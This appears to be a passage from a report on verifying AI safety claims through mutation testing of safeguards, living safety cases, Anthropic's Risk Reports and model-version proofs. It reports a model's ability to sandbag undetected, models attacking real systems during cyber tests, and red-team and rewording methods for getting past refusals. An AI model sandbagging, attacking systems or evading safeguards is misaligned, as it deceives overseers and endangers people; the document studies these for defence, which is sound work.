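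However, *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites research by Mike Papadakis and colleagues that found only a weak relationship between mutation scores and real fault detection after controlling for the number of tests. Larger sets of tests catch more mutants and more real faults, so the two can rise together even if mutants add little information. The surviving mutants are therefore more useful than the score, because each one is a specific fault that the tests miss, even if the score predicts little about future faults.

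### Twenty faults in the chemistry filter

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical chemistry filter extends it to German, adds a second filter that checks the model's replies, and updates the card to describe both. An engineer then makes 20 mutants to check whether the tests would detect a failure.

| Part of the system | Examples of planted faults | Mutants | Equivalent | Detected | Survived |
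|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Switch it off; read only the latest message; raise the score needed for a refusal | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Languages | Let German messages skip the filter | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| System prompt | Delete the clause that tells the model to answer school chemistry questions | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Output filter | Switch it off; raise the score needed to block a reply | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
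| Total | | 20 | 2 | 12 | 6 |

Two mutants have no effect. The input filter gives scores in steps of 0.05, so raising its threshold from 0.51 to 0.54 changes no decision. The list of languages also happens to contain German twice, so deleting one entry makes no difference. That leaves 18 mutants, of which the tests detect 12:

> mutation score = 12 / (20 − 2) = 67%

All six surviving mutants are in the output filter. The tests miss them because the input filter refuses 384 of the 400 hazardous requests before the model sees them, leaving the output filter at most 16 replies to check. The test requires only 380 refusals, so it would pass even with the output filter switched off. The card's claim about the output filter may be true, but no test supports it. The engineer could test the claim by also running the 400 requests with the input filter switched off.

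The score alone would not have pointed to the output filter. It is also imprecise: the Wilson interval for 12 out of 18 is 44% to 84%. Even that interval assumes the engineer drew the mutants at random from all the faults that might occur, which nobody knows how to do.

To check the test of a stated limitation, the engineer has to plant an improvement. If the card states that the filter misses most French requests, a suitable mutant would translate French messages into English before filtering them. The expected-failure test should then raise an alert. If it doesn't, the warning could stay on the card long after the filter starts catching most of those requests.

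Real system cards also contain claims that a given set of tests doesn't cover. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) identified 56 safety claims in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. By its count, outsiders could test 29 of them by sending prompts. Its 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of refusals, tested only 17 of those 29. A mutant that violated only one of the other 12 claims would survive these requests, although Anthropic and OpenAI may have their own tests that would detect it.

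### What tests of agents miss

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted faults in ten workflows where several AI agents divide up a job. In one workflow, an agent that answers common questions must not change customers' seat bookings. If someone lifts that restriction, the agent still answers most questions correctly, so tests that check whether customers get their answers still pass.

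The researchers ran 1,084 mutants against three sets of tests that imitate common practice: a developer's quick checks of the main paths, a random tenth of all the possible tests, and one or two tasks for each agent. The table shows the share of mutants each set detected, from lowest to highest.

| Planted fault | Detectable mutants | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool that an agent needs | 62 | 71–100% |
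| Forbid a tool that an agent needs | 63 | 62–97% |
| Allow a tool that an agent must not use | 125 | 49–62% |
| Delete an agent's instructions | 37 | 27–38% |

The tests were better at detecting when an agent had lost a tool it needed than when it had gained one it shouldn't have. This makes sense because losing a restriction rarely stops an agent from doing what the customer asked. Among the 177 mutants that could be made to call a forbidden tool, the three sets of tests detected between 40% and 56%.

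These sets are simple imitations of companies' tests, so the real tests may do better or worse. Every agent also ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now dated model. A fourth set, with a test for every agent, tool, restriction and handoff, scored 100%, but only because the researchers defined a detectable mutant as one that this set detected. They also stress that the three weaker sets detected just 19% to 28% of the mutants that deleted a restriction. The tool stayed unavailable in those mutants anyway, so the deletions were hard to detect but not dangerous.

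Rehan's tool, which writes agents' prompts from specifications, plants faults in those prompts. Each of the four specifications lists five to seven plausible mistakes, such as skipping an identity check. An AI model rewrites the finished prompt to include one of them, and a separate step checks whether the agent's behavior has changed. If five attempts produce no change, that mistake doesn't count toward the score. In the experiments, 87% of the mistakes changed the agent's behavior.

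The tests detected an average of 96% of the working mutants for the original agents and 100% for the updated ones. In the original agents, the tests missed two faults at least once. One made a data agent invent numbers and was missed in one of three runs. The other made an incident-response agent skip its runbook (its written procedure) and was missed both times.

Rehan warns that excluding mutants that didn't take effect may make the tests' score too high. Counting them all as undetected would lower the overall score to about 85%. The perfect score for the updated agents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Rehan used the same list of mistakes for both versions, so no mutant targeted the features the update added. And although the visible tests caught every mutant, they missed the failures that the hidden tests revealed.

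### When a surviving mutant is not a gap

If a mutant survives, somebody has to work out whether any test could have detected it. No program can do this in every case. Budd and colleagues showed that a program that generates mutation-adequate tests would also have to decide whether two programs are equivalent, which is impossible in general.

Testers therefore use shortcuts. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) generated 60,780 mutants in three Python libraries and kept a surviving mutant only if an AI model could, within eight attempts, write a test that passed on the original code and failed on the mutant. This gives good evidence that the remaining survivors reveal real gaps in the tests, but it discards any fault too subtle for the model to expose.

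*Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) points out that duplicate mutants also distort the score. If three of the six mutants in the output filter disable it in different ways, one gap counts three times, and removing the two duplicates would raise the score from 67% to 75%. Other conventions matter as much. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, leaving out mutants in code that no test runs raises one score from 26% to 41%. Two companies' scores are therefore hard to compare unless both publish their counting rules.

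*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) suggests another shortcut. Its mutants corrupt messages between the parts of a self-driving car, for example by hiding an obstacle from the planning software for one second. A test weakly kills a mutant if the car's steering or throttle changes, and strongly kills it if the car also breaks a safety rule it would otherwise have obeyed. The distinction would be useful for safeguards, since a filter's verdict can change without a harmful reply reaching anyone.

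Shin would treat a mutant as equivalent if it leaves the car's controls unchanged in every test. This is risky because it relies on the tests whose quality is in question. In the chemistry example, if the model itself declines the 16 requests that get past the input filter, disabling the output filter would change nothing in any test. The rule would then discard all six survivors and raise the score from 67% to 100%. Shin's paper is a proposal without experiments, and Shin notes that nobody has shown that the coupling effect holds for driving.

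Even "switch off the filter" can describe several mutants. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied a gateway from their own research group that screens an agent's tool calls for prompt injection. Checks that take little compute settle the clear cases, a small neural classifier handles the borderline ones, and the gateway blocks most of what remains unresolved. On 25,000 prompts, switching off the classifier changed 674 decisions if borderline inputs continued to the later checks, 135 if they stayed unresolved, and 12 if the gateway treated them as attacks.

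The researchers then left the classifier in place but made it give the same answer every time. When it always answered "attack", the gateway corrected 12 mistakes. When it always answered "harmless", 140 more attacks got through. The classifier's answers could therefore affect only 152 decisions, all of them on attacks, so even a perfect classifier could do no better than one that always answered "attack". If a mutant of this classifier survives, the tests may be fine, and the document may be what needs correcting if it presents the classifier as an important layer of protection.

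A mutant can also survive because the safeguard itself is weak. In a simulated gateway built from public classifiers, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş created 200 mutants, each replacing the same classifier's verdicts with a different set of random ones. The 25,000 prompts detected all 200 mutants, but a separate set of 2,003 detected only nine. That set was much smaller, and on its borderline inputs the real classifier was barely better than guessing, so random verdicts performed almost as well.

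The same simulation shows that an ordinary regression test and a fixed-answer check are better at detecting different faults. In 42 versions of the gateway, the researchers moved the classifier's threshold so that it flagged 30% of harmless inputs instead of 5%. The regression test, which compares decisions before and after a change, detected this fault in 15 versions, and the fixed-answer check detected it in eight. The researchers then broke the rule that releases inputs the classifier has judged harmless. The regression test detected that fault in 20 versions, and the fixed-answer check detected it in all 42.

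### Random replies and cost

The chemistry example assumed that each test gives the same result every time. When replies are random, a test can fail by chance and make a mutant seem detected. Even an unchanged filter may fail the English test about one run in eight. If the engineer ran that test once on each of the six output-filter mutants, the chance of at least one false detection would be 55% (1 − (7/8)⁶), and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the tests cover the output filter.

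Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times and counted a mutant as detected only if at least two runs differed from the original's usual behavior. In the chemistry example, requiring two failures out of three would cut the chance of a false detection from 55% to 23%. The engineer could also measure how often the tests fail by chance by running the unchanged system several times as if it were a mutant, much as Kaya used 8-bit copies. A successful call to a forbidden tool is a more reliable sign, because it can't be a random fluctuation if the original system blocks every such call.

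Repeated runs make mutation testing expensive. Sending 400 requests three times to each of 20 mutants produces 24,000 replies, before adding any tests in German or with harmless requests. Kahani and Bagherzadeh saved money by running only the tests connected to the part they had changed, which kept the average to about 27 agent runs per mutant, but they would have missed any effect on other parts of the workflow.

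Small teams can probably still afford some mutation testing. Rehan's whole process, including writing the prompt and the tests, typically cost $2 to $3 and took 30 to 60 minutes for each version of an agent. A developer doesn't need to repeat mutation testing after every update, because it checks the tests rather than the product. It makes the most sense when the tests change or the system gains a new safeguard.

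### Faults nobody thought to plant

A mutation score covers only the faults that somebody chose to plant. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) removed five safety mechanisms, one at a time, from software that controls which tool calls an agent can make. Their 43 tests detected all five mutants. Removing the check on which suppliers are eligible caused 15 tests to fail, but removing the limit on what information suppliers receive caused only two to fail.

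Waghmare and Sufi write that their "small mutant set cannot establish mutation adequacy". Tests that detect only 55% of faults would still detect all five mutants about 5% of the time (0.55⁵), and the five were not a random sample. The experiment also used scripted requests and no language model, so the tests were never run on replies that vary randomly. In a separate check, the software accepted a record of a supplier change that contained no test cases, because a rule that every case must pass is met when there are no cases.

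Developers can draw on more than their own ideas for mutants. Shin recommends starting from a hazard analysis, which works backward from an accident to the failures that could cause it. Past incidents are another source. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), an AI model reads a program's existing tests and writes a subtle bug that they might miss. A larger set of tests then confirms that the bug is real. Few safeguards have a larger, trusted set of tests for confirming mutants, so people would have to check many of them by hand.

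The best evidence that this work catches faults nobody planted comes from coding benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified gives AI agents 500 real programming problems and accepts a solution if it passes the project's tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to write tests for code that the existing tests missed. The model then wrote plausible but wrong solutions that still passed the tests, and wrote new tests to reject them.

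The 30 leading agents had submitted 11,041 solutions that passed the original tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. In one problem, the original test tried only passwords stored as text, so 25 solutions passed even though they failed when a password was a number.

Those 2,184 faults were not planted, so the result gives some support to the coupling effect. It doesn't show how much the mutants contributed, because the tests for missed code probably caught some of the faults. The count also depends on the new tests being right. Yu and colleagues loosened tests that rejected correct alternatives, but the tests may still reject a few valid solutions.

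Testers have to alter the requests, not just the safeguard, to learn whether the tests would notice a change in what people send to it. Moshood and colleagues reworded their benchmark requests in 1,836 ways and sent the results to both models. Automated graders flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with the new version. People who checked these cases confirmed only 19, so a developer who trusted the graders would have greatly overestimated how often this happened.

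The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine claims that the researchers could check in this way, though at least one of the contradictions is debatable. Anthropic's system card states that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", and the researchers counted a list of slurs as a counterexample. But the quoted sentence describes results on a question-answering benchmark about bias, and it could still be true of those results.

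## Living safety cases

A developer with good regression tests still has to work out what one failed test means for its other claims. If a filter weakens, the claim about that filter becomes false, and the broader claim that the product is safe to offer to the public may be false too. A safety case records how the broad claim depends on the narrow ones. In a living safety case, the owners use that record to decide what to recheck whenever something changes.

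### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result, a log or an expert's assessment. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, or why several narrow claims together support a broad one.

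*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. The scope covers who can use the system, which safeguards are running, and which later changes would require an updated case. The paper, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, recommends that reviewers treat a system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A safety case has to explain why test results are good enough, whereas a system card can report dozens of results without that explanation.

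To keep a safety case current, its owners first record which evidence and which parts of the system each claim rests on. They then attach safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities each tied to one claim, with a threshold that shows when the claim has failed. For example, if a case assumes that refusal training works at a certain rate, Buhl and Sett's team would have the developer track the actual rate after release. Most companies already monitor their products, but an ordinary dashboard doesn't show which safety claims a bad number undermines.

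When an indicator crosses its threshold or a component changes, the owners reopen every claim that depends on it. A reopened claim may still be true, but nobody should rely on it until someone has checked it.

### A small case for the chemistry filter

Suppose the developer of the invented chemistry filter wants to claim that at most 2% of the 400 hazardous requests on its list, or eight requests, get a harmful answer in English chat. An input filter checks each request and an output filter checks each reply. To be cautious, the developer assumes that the model itself never refuses.

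| Part of the case | Statement | What it rests on | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | At most 8 of the 400 requests get a harmful answer | Claims 1, 2 and 3 | More than 8 do |
| Claim 1 | The input filter refuses at least 95% of the requests | Test result (384 of 400); the input filter's version and settings | It refuses fewer than 380 |
| Claim 2 | The output filter blocks at least 60% of the harmful replies to requests that get through | Test result (12 of 16); the output filter's version; which requests get through | It blocks less than 60% |
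| Claim 3 | Every English chat goes through both filters | Routing settings; logs | Any answered chat lacks a verdict from either filter |
| Scope | Almost all customers use the model for chat | Traffic records (2% agents) | Agents exceed 5% of traffic |

If the input filter refuses at least 95% of the requests, at most 20 get through. If the output filter then blocks at least 60% of the replies to those 20, at most eight harmful answers reach a user. The argument also depends on Claim 3, because the test would not apply to a chat that skipped a filter.

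Now the engineer changes the input filter to read only the latest message, as in the earlier example. According to the record, Claim 1 depends on the filter's settings, so the developer reopens it before running any test. The developer must also reopen Claim 2, even though the output filter hasn't changed, because different requests will now get past the input filter. The main claim depends on Claims 1 and 2. Claim 3 can stay closed, since every chat still goes through both filters.

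In the new tests, the input filter refuses 364 requests, so Claim 1 is false. The output filter blocks 27 (75%) of the 36 replies that now reach it, so Claim 2 still holds. But nine harmful answers get through, one too many for the main claim to hold. The developer can restore the old setting, improve a filter, or withdraw the claim.

If the output filter had blocked 28 replies, the main claim would still have been true even though Claim 1 was false. The developer would have had to write a new argument, because the old one starts from the 95% figure, which no longer holds. The developer would have had to correct the model card's sentence about the input filter either way.

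The scope also needs an indicator. The traffic threshold would alert the developer long before agents made up most of the product's use, even if every test on the list still passed.

All this depends on an accurate record. If nobody had noted that Claim 2 depends on which requests get through, the claim would have stayed closed. The developer might then have kept citing a result from 16 requests that no longer represented the problem.

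### A pattern for systems that keep changing

Lee, Zhu and colleagues offer a reusable outline for this kind of upkeep, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. Its main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. The developer supports the claim in four ways:

- It shows that the update followed a set procedure, including a way to undo it.
- It compares the new version with the old one on safety tests and finds no statistically significant decline.
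- It shows that the safety performance indicators are within limits it set in advance.
- It keeps a record of who rechecked and approved the revised case.

The evidence should be dated and linked to earlier versions, so that a reviewer can see which system each result belongs to. According to the review, the idea of linking claims to live measurements comes from earlier work by Cârlan and colleagues on "dynamic" safety cases.

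The comparison between versions is the weakest part. A test that is too small can miss a decline, and small declines can add up. Suppose an update makes the chemistry filter answer eight requests it used to refuse and refuse four it used to answer. McNemar's test gives a value of 0.75, far below the 3.84 needed for significance. Ten such updates could each pass, yet together they would reduce the filter's refusals by 40, or 10 percentage points. Comparing every version with the original release as well as the previous version would prevent this.

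The pattern also works less well for a company that builds on someone else's model. If the provider changes the model without the company knowing, an update procedure doesn't help, and the company would have to rely on its indicators.

The outline is a proposal so far. The paper's one case study, of a government system for scoring bids, uses a different pattern, which compares an AI system with the human process it replaces.

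### The May 2025 case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* is much more detailed. Researchers from the AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and elsewhere wrote it for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. Its main claims, slightly simplified, are:

The safety case's main claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of a certain class of harm above a threshold, T. Three main claims support this. The first is that the assistant could raise the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route. The second is that the risk from that route stays below T if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies. This second claim rests on three others, which are that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month, that its tests give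 a cautious upper limit on the risk one month ahead, and that this limit is currently below T. The last of the three main supporting claims is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use.

The evidence for Claim 2.2 begins with a red team, people the developer pays to try to get around the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a real attacker would need. The developer measures how much time each red-team member spends for each request the assistant fulfills. It tests some safeguards separately, such as account bans, which would interrupt the main test. The developer instead tells members when it would have banned them and adds the time it would take to get a new account.

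The next step converts this time into risk. Suppose a harmful project needs 30 answers, and an attacker can make use of three a day. Without safeguards, that takes ten days. If getting around the safeguards adds 25 days, the attacker needs 35 days to reach the same chance of success, and many novices would give up first. The developer combines the delay with experts' estimates of how long people persist, then calculates:

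> risk = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success
>
> added risk = risk with the safeguarded assistant − risk with no assistant

In an invented example, there are 20 attempts a year, each success causes 1,000 units of harm, and each attempt has a 0.10% chance of success without the assistant, so the existing risk is 20 units a year. If the safeguarded assistant raises the chance to 0.13%, the risk is 26 units, so the assistant adds 6. If T is 10, the developer can release it.

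#### The one-month rule

The red team keeps testing after release because many more people can then look for weaknesses. It also watches for methods that others have found. The developer has to act on a forecast of how high the risk would be in a month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and that figure must stay below the threshold T.

In the invented example, the assistant adds 6 units of risk today. If the forecast is 9, the developer can carry on. If it rises to 11, the developer has up to a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access, even though today's figure is still 6. The rule works because harmful projects take time, so risk climbs gradually after a safeguard fails. In one of the paper's simulations, the risk took three months to reach the threshold after someone found a way around all the safeguards, which left ample time for a one-month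 response.

The paper acknowledges that its choice of a month is arbitrary. A developer would need a shorter period for harms that take only days, which the paper leaves as an open problem. The paper also calls its risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so a developer should not treat a forecast of 9 against a limit of 10 as a comfortable margin.

The paper is also inconsistent about when the month begins. In the summary, it begins when the developer notices that risk is rising toward the threshold. In the full case, it begins when the developer identifies risk above the threshold. If "risk" in the full case means current risk instead of forecast risk, the assistant could be above the threshold for a month without the developer breaking the rule. The surrounding claims make clear that the stricter version is the intended one, but a regulator would want a real developer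 to fix the sentence.

#### Are the tested safeguards the deployed ones?

The calculation assumes that the safeguards protecting the public are at least as hard to get around as those the red team faced. In the example, the two sets differ only in how often the developer repairs weaknesses. During the test, it does so after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, while in public use it does so every 24 hours.

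This could make the tested safeguards stronger than the real ones. The paper's justification is the experts' judgment that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. If that judgment is wrong, the test overstates the protection.

In a real product, the assumption that the deployed safeguards match the tested ones would probably be the first to fail. A new system prompt, a compressed copy of the model or a filter that reads only the latest message could each make the deployed safeguards weaker. The red team's results would look as good as before because they describe the older system. A living safety case would need to list the exact configuration the red team tested, and its maintainers would need to reassess the assumption whenever the deployed configuration differs.

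The evidence for Claim 3 has a similar gap. It consists of the developer's policies and a judgment that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. It doesn't cover an employee who switches off a safeguard by accident.

Some of the evidence is also out of date. The paper argues that the model behaves the same way in tests as in public, partly on the grounds that language models can't fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing. GPT-6 Astra's ability to underperform undetected now casts doubt on that premise. The claim might still hold, because the paper also argues that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause this kind of harm, but the claim's owners would have to reassess it.

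### Experience in other industries

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Other industries adopted them after a series of accidents raised doubts about the older approach, in which a company showed that its design followed a list of rules. A company could follow every rule and still miss a danger that no rule covered.

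Self-driving vehicles are the closest parallel to AI products, because their software changes after sale. UL 4600, a voluntary standard that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, calls for a safety case and for safety performance indicators to check it on the road. A manufacturer might claim that its cars leave cyclists enough room. An indicator would count how often a car passes too close, so the company could learn that the claim was false before anyone got hurt. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for driving, so the manufacturer has to argue that the vehicle is safe enough, and the quality of both the argument and its reviewers is very important.

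The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Those who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

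More frequent updates would not have solved that problem. A team that already believes the system is safe can revise its case every month and approve it every time. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision, and cite a 2008 warning about "shelf-ware", meaning cases that nobody reads once a regulator has accepted them. An indicator with a threshold fixed in advance offers some protection against both, because its readings can conflict with the conclusions of the people who wrote the case, though they can still choose a threshold that is easy to meet.

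There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl, Sett and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, on this lack of evidence. They also cite a NASA-commissioned study for the finding that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill published that study in 2017 after surveying the literature and interviewing practitioners. Practitioners' views are useful evidence because they have seen safety cases succeed and fail, but they also have a professional stake in the method. A direct test would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and industries that adopt safety cases usually make other changes too.

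### The dispute over frontier AI safety cases

Habli and his co-authors, all at the University of York, still favor safety cases, but they say AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. An aircraft is safe to fly, they argue, because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. Most safety cases for frontier AI start with a finished model and rely on tests having found nothing too dangerous.

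They want developers to identify hazards first, then record what they did about each one, from the choice of training data to the model's retirement. They also object to proposals for separate safety cases for separate stages, such as pretraining, because a decision at one stage can create a danger at another. They add that if AI developers skip these steps, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

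The criticism fits the May 2025 example fairly well. That case has detailed plans for the period after release, but it covers training mainly by listing safeguards already in place. The criticism is less fair to the Centre for the Governance of AI. Buhl, Sett and colleagues recommend starting the case during development, tracking indicators after release, and updating the case at regular intervals or after events such as the discovery of a new jailbreak. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but consider it too brief.

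In the AI Security Institute's *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write that safety cases are probably most useful currently for decisions inside companies. For example, after a jailbreak appears online, an incident team could consult one to check whether the existing safeguards already account for it. They add that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that frontier AI systems are safe, so "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". A paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI similarly advised decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods improve, but said developers should start writing them immediately for practice. Marie Buhl is the first author of both papers, so their views are not fully independent.

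The two sides therefore agree that current safety cases can't certify a frontier model as safe, but they disagree about what is missing. The York researchers think developers have neglected established methods, while the AI Security Institute puts more weight on unsolved scientific problems, such as how far to trust a test that a model might deliberately fail.

The York researchers have the better argument about keeping safety cases up to date. Recording hazards, decisions and dependencies from the start requires no scientific breakthrough, and without those records a developer can't know which parts of the case to re-examine. But not everything from older industries carries over to AI. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out, traditional cases assume a stable design whose parts engineers understand, and aircraft software stays fixed after certification. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect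 many of the quantitative methods to struggle with AI.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection. He thinks that writing safety cases makes people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The Nimrod case shows why someone might worry about this. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The reply is reasonable, but it describes safety cases done well, and Greenblatt is concerned about how companies will do them in practice.

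### Does any developer keep a published case current?

There is no clear public example of an AI developer that reopens individual claims in a safety case whenever its system changes, though Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest. Google DeepMind's safety framework mentions safety cases. Companies may also maintain some internally, but outsiders can't check those.

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) completed a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might act against its developers' wishes. It published its first full Risk Report in February 2026 and its second in August. The August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, makes eight numbered claims. Claim 3, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, has four numbered subclaims.

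Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must either keep its safeguards in line with the last report or track and report the differences. This is an unusually direct commitment to keep a document consistent with the system it describes.

The policy, however, generally lets Anthropic wait until the next report to disclose a change in its safeguards. Anthropic must publish an analysis sooner if it has a significantly more capable or riskier model, but not if it weakens a filter on an existing model. A reader could therefore rely on an outdated description for up to six months.

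#### The filters that were off

The August report corrected a serious error in the first one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their replies. About 50,000 people, mostly screened by outside vendors, had access to these platforms.

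A review of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It still raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

The incident also shows the limits of updating a case. The February report did not cover the feedback platforms, so it contained no claim about them to reopen. An indicator based on the filters' logs would not have revealed the problem, because the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging. Claim 3 in the chemistry case treats a missing verdict as a failure, so it would have revealed the problem, but only if the developer had remembered to count the contractors' chats.

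#### Ratings, tests and thresholds

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after the incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cyber tests. The company wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty. This was cautious, but because the company changed the rating without changing the argument, a reader can't trace the new rating to a claim that failed.

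Some of the tests used as evidence are also becoming less informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the report's explanation of why Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in its earlier assessments: its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A safety performance indicator based on such a test would never raise an alert, however much the model improved. Owners of a living case have to retire indicators that have reached their ceiling and re-examine the claims that relied on them.

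The standard can change too. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August report, Anthropic states that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic lists the change near the start of the report, but someone who compared only the conclusions of the two reports could mistake a change in the standard for a finding about the models.

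#### Outside reviews

A safety case can be up to date and still be unconvincing. The February report's section on AI systems that automate research argued that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and criticized the rigor of the argument. METR (2026) released the original and updated versions of the review together in May, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can follow changes in the criticism as well as in the report.

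METR reviewed the August report's misalignment section under tighter limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers could therefore assess the argument but not independently check whether the safeguards worked as described. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future because it agreed to this review before Anthropic announced broader access for outside evaluators in October.

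## Tying a document to a system, and the duty to update it

Readers of a system card, like METR's reviewers, usually cannot check the safeguards themselves. A developer can reduce this problem by recording exactly which system each statement describes, and lawmakers can require the developer to revise the statement when that system changes.

### What the developer has to record

Suppose the developer of the invented chemistry filter wants the claim "refuses at least 95%" to refer to only one system. Naming the model isn't enough, because a change to any of five parts of the system could make the claim false or change its meaning.

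| Part | What to record | A change the record would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact weight files | A compressed copy replaces the original |
| System prompt | The full text | Someone adds an instruction about school chemistry |
| Filters | Each filter's version and settings | The input filter starts reading only the latest message |
| Routing | The rules that decide which model and filters handle a request | Some requests go to a fallback model |
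| Content policy | The version in force | The developer decides to allow a question it used to refuse |

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper on undisclosed steering of models' replies, would add the sampling settings and the software that runs the model. It also proposes a signed, tamper-evident log of every change.

Some APIs let customers set the temperature to zero or fix the random seed. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, these settings only reduce variation within one snapshot of the system. The provider can still replace that snapshot.

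### What a content hash covers

Replicate's content hashes are one way to identify a deployed version, since finding two different files with the same hash is practically impossible. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can go back to the version they tested.

The hash covers only the files in the package. If a filter runs as a separate program in front of the model, somebody could switch it off without changing the model's hash. The engineer limited the chemistry filter to the latest message by changing one setting and no weights, so a hash of the model would not have revealed that change either.

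The developer could solve this by hashing all five parts, listing the hashes in one file, and printing that file's hash on the card. This would not reveal the system prompt or the filter's settings. Attackers might try to guess a short prompt by hashing thousands of candidates, but the developer can prevent that by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it.

A matching hash shows that the listed files haven't changed. If the hash differs, the developer would still need regression tests to find out whether the claims on the card hold, because correcting a typo in the prompt changes the hash just as disabling a filter does.

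Customers also can't compute the hash of files on someone else's server. Even at Replicate, they have to trust that the provider is running the package it names.

### Proving which model answered

Several research groups are trying to replace that trust with evidence. *Sable* (2026), which presents one such system, sets out the goal as a formula:

> y = F(W, x, r)

Here x is the prompt, r is a random seed that the provider did not choose, and y is the reply. W stands for the weights, which the provider fixed in advance by publishing a commitment, a code that works much like a hash. The provider has to show that the reply came from those weights.

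*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines the requirements for such a scheme. The commitment must be binding, so that a provider cannot later claim it referred to a different model. Honest replies must pass the check, and replies from another model must fail it, except with some small probability.

The evidence can take four forms: a cryptographic proof, a signed record from trusted hardware, a statistical comparison of outputs, or a rerun of the calculation by someone else. According to *Sable*, only the cryptographic proof lets anyone check the reply at any later time without having the weights or trusting a person or a chip.

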